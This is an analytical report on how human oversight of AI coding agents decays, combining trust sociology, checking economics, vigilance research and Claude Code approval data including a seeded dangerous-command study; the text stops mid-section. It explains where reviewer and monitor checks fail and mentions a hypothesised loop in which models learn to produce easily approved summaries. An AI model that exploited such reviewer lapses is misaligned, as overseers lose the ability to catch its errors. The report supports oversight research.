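# How human oversight of AI turns from checking the work into trusting the institution

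## Checking, relying and trusting a system

Human oversight of AI means giving people the task of watching what an AI system does and the power to stop or correct it. Companies use it to catch mistakes, and some laws require it. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent changes files and sends messages, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads about it. Many agents therefore pause before certain actions and show a permission prompt, which asks a person, called the reviewer, to approve the next action. This assumes that the reviewer judges the action before approving it. Reviewers often do so at first, but less as they come to depend on the tool, the company that built it and the procedures around both. Sociologists described this kind of dependence on impersonal systems decades before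 AI agents existed, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

Suppose an employer gives a software engineer a coding agent. In the first week she reads every command the agent proposes, looks up the options she doesn't recognise, opens the files it wants to change, and finds nothing to object to. By the tenth week she approves the prompts without reading them, often while talking to a colleague. Nobody told her to stop reading, and she could not say when she stopped. She may well be right to feel safe, but if the agent proposes to delete the wrong folder, she will not catch it. She now depends on how the developer trained the model, on a sandbox (an environment that isolates the agent from everything else) that she has never tested, and on assurances from a company whose staff she has never met.

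### What a click of approval can mean

Verification means judging a piece of work on evidence that does not depend solely on the word of whoever produced the work. Much of what people call checking does not meet this condition. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, an engineer who reads the report carefully and approves the work has not verified anything yet. She would have to run the tests herself or look at output that the agent could not have written. If the agent also wrote the tests, running them would only partly verify the work.

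Reliance is acting as if the work is sound, whether or not anyone has checked it. Every approval involves reliance, because the command then runs. People can rely on work they don't think is good. An engineer with a release due at five may approve a change she thinks is dubious, and she then relies on it as much as she would if she thought it was sound.

Trusting adds an attitude to relying. Someone who trusts expects the work to be sound, more firmly than her evidence alone would support, and stands to lose something if she is wrong. System trust is trust in how an impersonal system works, such as money or science, rather than in a known person. Institutional trust is system trust in an organisation and its procedures. In this report, these are the organisations and procedures that build, test and vouch for an AI system.

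Three engineers might approve the same request from an agent, to delete a folder of old log files, for different reasons. The first has listed the folder's contents and confirmed that nothing else uses them. The second doesn't know what the folder holds and has no particular view of the agent, but the prompt is blocking her work. The third hasn't looked either, and approves because the agent has always got this sort of thing right. The approval log shows three identical entries, so a manager who counts approvals can't tell which engineer checked the request, which was impatient and which trusted the agent.

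Nobody checks everything, either. The engineer who listed the folder trusted that the listing was accurate. In *Trust and Power*, which first appeared in 1968, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argues that a person with no trust at all could not get out of bed in the morning. Such a person could not even distrust anything in particular, since taking precautions against one thing means trusting something else. So a reviewer always trusts something, but between the first week and the tenth, she changes what she trusts and how much she relies on it.

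### How far a good record goes

The engineer would probably say that she learned to trust the agent from experience. Experience alone lets her infer that the agent should work again because it has worked before. Möllering's *The Leap of Faith* recounts that Georg Simmel, who wrote about trust in *The Philosophy of Money* at the start of the twentieth century, called this kind of inference "a weak form of inductive knowledge". His examples were the farmer's belief that his crops will grow and the trader's belief that people will want his goods.

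The induction from a clean record can be weak. Suppose the engineer read 400 commands in her first week and all of them were fine. Let p be the agent's error rate, the share of its actions that somebody should have refused or corrected. If errors are independent, the chance of 400 clean commands in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0075. By the usual statistical standard, then, her clean week is compatible with an error rate as high as one in 133, which would produce an average of three bad commands a week at the same workload. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The calculation also assumes that she would have recognised a bad command and that later work resembles earlier work. The second assumption looks especially doubtful, because people tend to hand bigger jobs to a tool that has done well on small ones.

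On Möllering's reading, Simmel did not count this sort of induction as trust proper, because trust contains a further element that he found hard to describe and compared to religious faith. Simmel placed trust between knowledge and ignorance, since someone who knew everything about another person would not need to trust them, and someone who knew nothing about them could not. In Möllering's own theory, which builds on this remark, good reasons, familiar routines and gradual experience all support trust but leave some uncertainty. A person trusts when she treats what is still uncertain as if it had already turned out well, a step Möllering calls "suspension". The sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985) write in *Trust as a Social Reality* that people reach this point when they no longer need or want any more evidence, a description that closely fits a reviewer.

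Luhmann would only partly accept an economist's objection that the engineer has made no leap. The economist might argue that reading a command takes twenty seconds, bad commands are rare and most of them do little harm, so she has stopped reading because it isn't worth the time. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first published in 1988) limits trust to cases where the possible damage may exceed the advantage a person is after, and holds that ordinary calculation is enough when the risks are acceptable. Calculation is therefore enough for approving a command that lists some files, but not for one that rewrites the customer database, where she saves twenty seconds and could lose the company's records. The economist's account also requires her to have some estimate of p and of the damage, and an engineer who clicks through both commands at the same speed has estimated neither.

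### Why trust moves from people to systems

Luhmann argued that trust reduces complexity for the people who have it. The future holds many more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, and trust is a way to "prune the future so as to measure up to the present" (Luhmann, *Trust and Power*, revised English edition, 2017). Lewis and Weigert explain how this works by comparing trust with prediction. Someone who predicts has to gather information about causes to rule out possible futures, and there are far too many to rule out in the time she has. A person who trusts instead lives as if certain possible things will not happen, so she does not have to rule them out one by one.

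In her first week, the engineer worked out what each command would do and what might go wrong. By the tenth week she had stopped planning for the possibility that the agent would destroy something important, and her mornings were free again. Lewis and Weigert add that distrust simplifies life too, because it prescribes a course of action, which is to be suspicious, monitor and call on the safeguards. A company rule that reviewers must read every command is organised distrust in this sense. It works, but it takes far more effort per command than trust does.

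Luhmann distinguishes personal trust from system trust by what supports each. Personal trust rests on an emotional bond between people who know each other, and the pain a betrayal would cause helps protect that bond. This can be enough in a small community, but people in a large society deal with strangers all day and need another basis for trust. Lewis and Weigert give the example of a customer who buys an appliance without hesitation from a salesperson she has never seen before, because a corporation backs the sale with a warranty. Similarly, people buy houses from strangers because they know the state will enforce the contract.

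Luhmann's standard example is money. *Systemvertrauen und Journalismus im Neoliberalismus*, a German book on system trust and journalism, quotes the passage in which he argues that anyone who counts on money to keep its value assumes that a system works, and places her trust in its working rather than in anyone she knows. According to the same pages, he thinks this trust comes easily because people pick it up more or less automatically by using the system, whereas trust in a person has to grow through acquaintance and start from nothing again with the next person. People come to trust money, for example, as one shop after another accepts their banknotes.

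People have less control over a system they trust than over a friend. A disappointed friend can complain and perhaps change how the other behaves, but the holder of a banknote can do nothing about inflation. Luhmann describes the person who trusts a system as knowing she cannot correct it, feeling exposed to events she cannot foresee, and having to go on trusting anyway, as if under a compulsion. What the system delivers to her depends on a long chain of other people's choices that she cannot retrace herself.

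Both points apply to the engineer. Each time she approves a command and it works, she learns to trust the system a little more, and this happens several hundred times a week. She cannot retrain the model or sit in on the developer's tests. She can refuse an individual command, which probably feels like control, but refusing it doesn't change the system that will produce the next one.

Luhmann also thought that system trust tends to go unnoticed. Because people cannot avoid it, they do not experience it as something they grant or withhold. They rarely discuss it in daily life, and he argued that this silence helps to keep it secure. Lewis and Weigert, following Luhmann, say that system trust depends on the appearance that "everything seems in proper order". A coding agent readily gives that appearance. Its summaries are neat and its progress bars fill up, and they would look the same if the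 sandbox had a security hole.

### Trust as a choice, and confidence without one

In his later essay, Luhmann draws a finer distinction, between trust and confidence, based on whether the person considers an alternative. Someone who leaves the house every morning without considering whether to carry a weapon shows confidence. Someone who hires a babysitter shows trust, because she knows that the evening could go badly and that she could stay at home instead. The distinction does not depend on how likely the bad outcome is. After a disappointment, a person who trusted regrets her own choice, while a person who was merely confident blames something outside herself.

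By this test the engineer has moved from trust to confidence. If the agent had wiped a folder in the first week, she would have asked herself why she let it, but in the tenth week she would more likely say that the tool had failed. She can still refuse any command when prompted, but she no longer thinks of approving one as a choice.

Luhmann thought people could move in both directions between confidence and trust. Elections can turn confidence in politics into trust, because they give people a way to refuse. If people come to believe that voting changes nothing, their trust turns back into confidence. Something similar could happen with permission prompts. A reviewer who refuses a command, then sees the agent propose a nearly identical one while her deadline stays the same, has some reason to conclude that refusing is pointless. If so, adding more prompts will not restore the choice unless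 refusals have consequences.

In 1968 Luhmann wrote of "system trust", but his later essay says that taking part in the economy or in politics requires confidence, not trust. *Systemvertrauen und Journalismus im Neoliberalismus* points out that he never announced or explained the change of terms, which has confused trust researchers since. The two versions can be combined. Both describe people who depend on a system they cannot correct, but in the later one, it also matters whether those people see themselves as having a choice. Luhmann says that everyone must have confidence in money to use it at all, but needs trust to save it or to choose one investment over another. A visit to the doctor can involve either confidence or trust, depending on how the patient sees it.

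People can likewise have system trust in an AI agent with or without considering the alternatives. A reviewer who still thinks she could go back to reading the work in full tomorrow is in a much better position to respond to bad news. Luhmann warned that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory, and we would need evidence about real reviewers to know whether they move from trust to confidence. His concepts can at least guide that research, which would look at whether people still see refusal as an option and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

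### Depending on a system without deciding to

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens took up the same problem with less emphasis on choice. *The Consequences of Modernity* (Giddens, 1990) describes two kinds of abstract systems. Symbolic tokens, of which money is the main example, pass between people who know nothing about each other. Expert systems are bodies of technical or professional knowledge that shape the surroundings people live in. (The term is unrelated to the early AI programs of the same name.) Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on what architects and builders know, and usually knows little of it herself. Giddens calls this kind of trust a faceless commitment, in contrast to commitments between people who meet. Both kinds of commitment are present at what he calls access points, where an outsider deals with a representative of the system.

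Giddens thinks that most trust in abstract systems is tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave people with few alternatives. Hardly anyone decides to depend on the electricity grid, for example. People grow up with it, arrange their lives around it, and would find it very hard to leave. He therefore objects to Luhmann's view of trust as a conscious choice among alternatives, and treats trust as a type of confidence that can continue without a specific decision.

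This tacit acceptance seems slightly at odds with something else Giddens believed. Möllering notes that Giddens endorsed Simmel's element of faith and wrote that trust "presumes a leap to commitment", which sounds like a distinct event. Perhaps people do go beyond their evidence, as the leap requires, but do it by carrying on as before, so they never feel themselves leap.

That would explain how the engineer could change without anyone noticing, including her. In the second week, the agent saved her an hour and her manager gave her another project. By the fifth week, the team was planning around the agent's speed. By the tenth, the agent was proposing more changes each day than she could read in a day. Because she had skipped the previous month's changes, she no longer knew the code well enough to judge new ones quickly. Each step was reasonable and none was a decision to stop checking, so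 the team never held a meeting where somebody could have objected.

The comparison with money and electricity has an important limit. An individual cannot leave the monetary system, but a company can slow an agent down, restrict its access or switch it off in an afternoon. If the engineer has no time to read the agent's work, that is because somebody set her workload, and her manager may still have an alternative that she does not. Claims that reliance on AI is "unavoidable" therefore deserve some suspicion, because they are often true of the reviewer but false of the organisation that employs her.

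Giddens knew that people can accept a system that is not safe. One of the epigraphs to his book is a passage by the writer James Bellini about the magazine *Soviet Life*. In March 1986, the magazine's English-language edition ran nine pages on the Chernobyl nuclear installation under the heading "Total Safety". The accident happened the following month. Readers of the article could see that the plant looked orderly, but they had no way to inspect a reactor.

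### The model, the safeguards and the organisation

When the engineer says she trusts "the agent", she could mean any of three things, and in her ten weeks she has learned much more about some of them than about others.

She knows most about the model, the trained network that generates the commands, because she has watched it work. Her evidence is weak and inductive, but it is at least about the model itself. It goes out of date whenever the developer ships a new version.

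The technical safeguards around the model include the sandbox, rules that block certain commands outright, and perhaps a second program that screens each action before it runs. She learns almost nothing about them from experience, because they matter only when the model goes wrong. If the model behaves well, she would see ten weeks without incident whether the sandbox was sound or badly configured. To find out which it is, she would need to attack the sandbox herself or read the results of someone who had.

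Then there is the organisation that vouches for both, usually the developer, which trained the model, designed most of the safeguards and states that they are adequate. Her employer's security team, which approved the purchase, may be a second guarantor. Their work reaches her only as documents and reputation, much as the warranty reaches the customer in Lewis and Weigert's shop.

The developer matters more here than it appears to, because nearly everything the engineer believes about the sandbox came from the developer. Her trust in the sandbox is therefore largely indirect trust in the developer. If the model issues a clumsy command, her opinion of the model falls, and her opinion of the safeguard that blocked the command may even rise. News that the developer had faked a safety test would be far worse, because she would no longer know what the safeguards do or what the model had been like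 before release. Luhmann mentions a similar event, the discovery that scientists falsified their data, when he describes how trust or confidence can collapse all at once.

We can find out which of the three a reviewer trusts by asking what news would make her start reading the commands again. Suppose the developer replaces the model overnight and tells the engineer, whose evidence all concerned the old one. If she reads every command for the next week, she trusted the model. If she keeps approving commands without reading them, she probably trusted the safeguards, or the developer's word that the new version is at least as good, even if she would never have put it that way. Her reaction to hearing that someone has switched off the sandbox would help show which. A reviewer who is unmoved by both announcements, but becomes concerned when she hears that the developer has dismissed its testing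 staff, trusts the institution. Whether the institution deserves that trust is a separate question, for which philosophers have proposed their own tests. A reviewer who wouldn't start reading again whatever she heard relies on the agent as much as anyone does, but it is hard to say that she trusts anything in particular.

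## Why checks lapse as the work grows

An engineer who stops reading an agent's commands by her tenth week may have correctly judged that reading them isn't worth the effort for her. Her employer could weigh the same effort against the benefits and decide that she should keep reading them.

### What a check is worth

Call the cost of one check c, which is mostly the reviewer's time. The check achieves something only if the action is bad and she notices. The chance that it is bad is the agent's error rate, p. The chance that she then notices is the catch rate, d, meaning the share of bad actions that this kind of check detects. By stopping a bad action she avoids a loss, L. An average check therefore saves p × d × L, and it pays only if

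p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes two minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, so its cost, c, is $2. It catches half of all bad commands, and a bad command costs $500 to fix. The check then pays only if p, the probability that a command is bad, is above 0.8 per cent. Reading every command is worthwhile if the agent gets one in fifty wrong, but not if it gets one in five hundred wrong, because each $2 check then saves only 50 cents on average.

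The engineer's calculation differs from the company's because she rarely bears the whole loss. If a tenth of it falls on her, perhaps as an evening of repairs and an awkward meeting, the error rate at which checking is worth her time rises to 8 per cent. Hardly any company would keep an agent that got one command in twelve wrong, so at almost any error rate the company would tolerate, checking is not worth it for her.

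The losses from bad commands also vary enormously. When a bad command could do $1 million in damage, a $2 check is worth the money even if only five commands in a million are bad. But the reviewer often has to read a command to find out how much harm it could do.

These problems get worse as the work grows. At two minutes each, checking 200 commands takes six hours and forty minutes, which is most of a working day. The economist Christian Catalini calls the limit "verification bandwidth", and *When we cannot keep up with verification*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises his argument that it stays roughly fixed while AI output grows. To keep up, a reviewer will read faster, which lowers both c and d. A ten-second glance costs 17 cents. If it catches one bad command in twenty, it is worth making whenever p is above about 0.7 per cent, a slightly lower threshold than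 for the two-minute check. Glancing can therefore make economic sense for a reviewer even though it misses 95 per cent of bad commands.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, an AI gives a wrong answer with probability p, and a person who corrects its answers chooses how much effort, e, to put in. Effort costs her c(e), and she catches an AI error with probability q(e), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays R for each right answer, extra effort raises her expected pay at the rate R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort raises her chance of catching an error. That reward shrinks as p falls, so R has to rise in proportion to 1/p to keep her effort steady. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the employer has to pay ten times as much for each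 right answer. Yin and colleagues also showed that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem. Under more elaborate rules the minimum payment may grow more slowly, but it still rises without limit as p approaches zero. They propose planting known errors and paying the reviewer to catch those, since the employer decides how many there are.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already found a special case of this, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer who understands the paradox may sensibly choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or remove the human altogether.

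There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, and Dell'Acqua reported that they were also less accurate. The accuracy result looks fragile. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's figures that recruiters scored about 72 per cent alone, 75 per cent with the weaker AI and 74 per cent with the stronger one. The stronger AI was right 85 per cent of the time, so its users would have done much better by accepting all its advice. Collins doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, but has more faith in the finding about time and effort.

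In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely affected the quality of their own judgement. Their bigger mistake was trusting themselves too much. When the AI was confident, they would have scored higher by following it. This looks like the opposite of rubber-stamping, but the tasks differ, because a fact-checker has to produce her own answer, whereas a reviewer facing a permission prompt only has to let the agent's answer stand.

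### Why a clean record misleads

A reviewer needs a value for p to use the formula, and she will probably take it from her own experience. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1 per cent and she approves 500 actions, of which about five are bad. If she catches 90 per cent of bad actions, the chance that she notices none of them is (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. That chance rises to 61 per cent if she catches only 10 per cent, and to 100 per cent if she has stopped looking.

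How much a clean record shows therefore depends on what share of errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer might want to tell this agent from a much better one that errs once in a thousand actions. If she is careful, a log of 500 actions with no problems found is 59 times as likely with the better agent, which is strong evidence. If her catch rate is 0.1, the same log is only 1.6 times as likely, so she has learned very little. Few people know their own catch rate, so the less careful reviewer will probably treat her log as equally strong evidence.

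Her mistake can then reinforce itself. Suppose she uses the $2 check with a catch rate of one half, and p is again 1 per cent. Each check saves $2.50, so it is worth doing. But she notices only half of the errors, takes p to be 0.5 per cent, and concludes that a check saves only $1.25, so she stops checking. From then on she notices no errors, so her estimate of p drifts towards zero and she becomes more confident.

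She can still learn from mistakes that cause visible damage. If the agent deletes a folder that a colleague needs that afternoon, she will hear about it. She is much less likely to hear about a security hole that nobody exploits for a year, or a wrong figure in a report that everyone believes. By the time someone finds such an error, it may be hard to trace it to one click among thousands.

### Watching for something rare

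Psychologists have known since the 1940s that the catch rate falls the longer people watch and the rarer the thing they are watching for. The calculations so far have assumed a fixed rate.

The first evidence came from British aircrews who watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a simulated display for two hours, and their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. A review of the first 75 years of research, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), adds that a telephone call, a half-hour break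 or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's studies. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a memo reminding staff to read every prompt may not help.

Researchers have since disagreed about why people miss signals. People may no longer be able to tell signals from the background, or they may have come to expect few signals and want more evidence before they report one. Many experiments support the second explanation, but some found a real loss of sensitivity, and the dispute continues. The 2025 review stresses a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. Each cause would need a different remedy. A reviewer who notices odd commands but lets them pass might report more of them if the manager welcomes false alarms, but this won't help a reviewer whose attention has wandered.

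The decline also does not appear in every task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In a two-hour radar-watching experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people responded more slowly over time when the screen showed 16 targets, but not when it showed 4 or 8.

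These findings apply best to someone who watches a live feed of an agent's work. The engineer's case is different because the agent interrupts her when it needs approval. The low-prevalence effect, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated in visual search, is a closer match. They asked people to look for a target in a series of displays. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport security staff also show the effect, and that drivers are more likely to miss hazards on the road when hazards are rare.

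The effect is hard to get rid of. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together (listed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and they also produced more false alarms. Other researchers have since had some success with motivation and with false feedback. Rewards also help if they favour the rare targets, though *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared still mattered more than the size of its reward. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people during a search and concluded that most misses happen when people's minds are wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

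A more reliable agent normally gets fewer errors past its reviewer, even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Wolfe's participants missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but in a thousand displays they would have missed only 3, compared with 35 when targets were common. The rate that matters for safety is p × (1 − d), where p is the agent's error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A better agent normally lowers this rate, but the rate can rise if the reviewer's catch rate collapses. If an agent errs in 1 per cent of its actions and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those errors, one action in a thousand is an error that gets through. If a new version errs in only 0.2 per cent of its actions, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 1.8 in a thousand, nearly twice as many as before.

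Competing work is a likely reason for such a collapse. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer is in this position when a manager fills the hours the agent saved with another project. Their review also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

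Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* that employers should stop relying on vigilance, because reliable automation erodes the alertness that monitoring needs and neither training nor better interfaces can repair this. They would instead require a person to make the decision at certain stages before the process can continue. There is good evidence that reliable automation erodes alertness, but the claim that this can't be repaired goes too far, since breaks, feedback and rewards all made some difference in the laboratory. Lehle and Kaesmayr also did not test their alternative, and people may come to click through the mandatory stages without really deciding anything.

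### Losing the ability to judge

Rest and better pay will not help a reviewer who no longer understands the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that an employer automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly.

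Bainbridge gave several reasons why the operator will struggle. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The machine usually hands over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. An operator also needs a sense of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A person can only judge whether they look acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do that. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She suspected that the first generation of supervisors were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work themselves, which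 their successors would not have. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Much of this also applies to the engineer, who lost her feel for the code when she stopped reading the changes. But she usually has more time than the operator. A pilot has to work out what is wrong while the aircraft keeps flying, whereas an agent at a permission prompt does nothing until somebody answers, so she could take a day to decide if her deadline allowed. Not everyone who works with automation drifts into trusting it. People who take pride in a skill sometimes go out of their way to keep using it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

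### How teams let checks go

Most reviewers belong to a team, and a team can stop checking even when each member behaves sensibly, for example because each assumes that somebody else has looked. Suppose two engineers review every change, and each would catch half of the errors if she worked alone. If they keep up that effort and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75 per cent. If each relaxes because of the other and her catch rate drops to a quarter, together they catch 44 per cent, which is less than one engineer would catch if she believed she was the only reviewer. Wolfe's group got no improvement from a second searcher, so this is a practical concern. The problem is worse when one of the supposed reviewers is a program and nobody on the team has looked up what it covers.

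Many agents' permission prompts also let people approve in bulk, through a "don't ask again" option that approves all later commands of the same kind. Suppose the engineer chooses it after seeing one harmless command, and it approves a thousand more. If one in a thousand is bad and costs the company $500, the expected loss from her click is $500, compared with 50 cents for an ordinary approval. She should think much harder before choosing this option, but she is most likely to choose it when she is tired of prompts.

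Managers add to the pressure when they set output targets. These targets measure how many tasks an engineer finishes, but they cannot measure the accidents she prevents, such as an agent deleting a database, because nobody can identify an accident that didn't happen. Time she spends reading the agent's work appears only as delay, so a target gives her more personal reason to skip checks without increasing her share of the loss if something goes wrong.

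Checks can also lapse through small exceptions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a known weakness in its booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the rockets' joints, which the design did not allow for. But the shuttles came back safely, so engineers analysed the damage and accepted it as a tolerable risk. When a later flight came back with slightly more damage, it seemed only a short step beyond what they had already accepted. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. Her account is unsettling because she found that people had followed the procedures and believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly.

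A software team might relax its checks in the same way. It has a rule that two people read any change to the payment code, and one Friday it skips the second reader to meet a deadline. Nothing breaks, so the team needs less of a reason to skip the second reader next time, and after a few months a new colleague learns that one reader is normal. Each uneventful release seems to confirm that the rule was too strict, but it is weak evidence because nobody did the second check. Vaughan's case is a limited guide here, because she studied a decision that ended in disaster, and teams also relax plenty of rules that really were too strict. A team can tell whether a rule was too strict only if it finds out what the skipped check would have caught.

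### Do agents wear their reviewers down?

The causes discussed so far involve incentives, attention and management. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more of the blame on how companies build and deploy agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that an agent's user has to do her own job while granting permissions, judging each step and trying to foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them. It asks for approval so often that she stops paying attention to what she approves, which they call approval fatigue. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Meanwhile, she practises the underlying work less and gets worse at judging it.

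They also describe a feedback loop that would make review less effective over time. Developers often train and evaluate models on how users respond. If developers treat a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of good work, a model could learn to produce the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The next reviewer would then find problems even harder to spot.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Decades of research show that attention fails when problems are rare and work piles up. The evidence that language models erode skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is far from showing that an engineer can no longer recognise a dangerous command. The training loop is a hypothesis, and they call the loop "potential". It is plausible, but it would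 occur only if developers trained models on raw approvals without checking whether the approved work was good.

The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" also conflates two processes that work at different speeds. Watching tires people within an hour or so, and a break restores them. Skill fades over months because the reviewer has stopped doing the work herself, not because she oversees it. Incentives could instead explain the lapses attributed to either process, since even a rested and highly skilled engineer may skip a check that brings her little benefit. An employer could test these explanations by planting known errors. If reviewers catch more of them after a break, fatigue was part of the problem. If reviewers who still write code by hand every week catch more than those who don't, lost skill was also part of it. If only a bonus for catches makes a difference, the problem was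 mainly incentives.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This distinction is fair, although people might still learn which prompts deserve attention. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because reading them takes attention that is already short and they can increase misplaced trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests a more hopeful reading. It treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and argues that explanations often failed in earlier studies because they didn't make checking any easier, which in the formula means that c stayed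 the same. A paragraph of the agent's reasoning gives the user more to read, but a short list of the files a command will change might cut a two-minute check to ten seconds without lowering the catch rate.

They recommend fewer and better-placed prompts, but also changes outside the agent's design: breaks, regular work without AI, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Ending those targets is up to managers, whichever agent they buy.

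Even so, the formula supports them on one important point about design, which is that risky prompts should look different from routine ones. Suppose an agent shows a reviewer 100 prompts a day and one action in a thousand is bad. A bad action costs $10,000 in the two prompts that concern customer data and $10 in the other 98. If each check costs $2 and catches half of all errors, reading the two risky prompts costs $4 and saves $10 on average, while reading all 100 costs $200 and saves about $10.50. If the prompts look alike, the reviewer cannot pick out the two risky ones without spending more than three hours on the rest, so approving everything unread becomes her cheapest option.

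## What trials and usage records show about reviewers

If approving every prompt unread is often a reviewer's easiest option, records of real use should show people doing it. Some of the fullest records come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

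Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written an allow-rule, which lets a class of commands run without asking, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, but Anthropic counted 5 per cent who allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent who allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes a folder, so these rules also allow nearly everything.

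Before a large task, Claude Code can show a plan of what it intends to do. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests, so they are evidently reading at least some of them. They may have given up on checking commands, or they may have shifted their attention to plans because a refusal there changes the most.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the figure is also what we would see if they were checking carefully. A reviewer refuses some bad actions and some good ones. If p is the agent's error rate, d is her catch rate and f is the share of good actions she refuses, her approval rate is

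1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f.

A reviewer who sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30 has an approval rate of 97 per cent, but her catch rate, the share of bad commands she refuses, could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. If 30 of the commands were bad and she refused exactly those, she caught them all. If 30 were bad and she refused 30 at random, she probably caught about one. If only two were bad, she may have approved both and refused 30 harmless commands because she had changed her mind about the task.

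A high approval rate isn't a warning sign by itself. If an agent errs once in 500 actions, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8 per cent of them. The 39 per cent figure for plans is just as hard to interpret, because people reject plans they dislike as well as plans that are wrong.

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which actions were bad, and in ordinary use nobody has a complete list. The errors most likely to be left off any list are the ones reviewers missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting known errors, called seeded faults, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

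### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The vendor then recorded whether the tester approved the command.

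The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also put the same commands through its auto mode, in which a program rather than the user screens each action, and this blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic also compared the program's and the testers' decisions on each command. The program blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the program missed, or about 5 per cent, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the program and the testers had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the program missed seem to have been unusually hard for people too.

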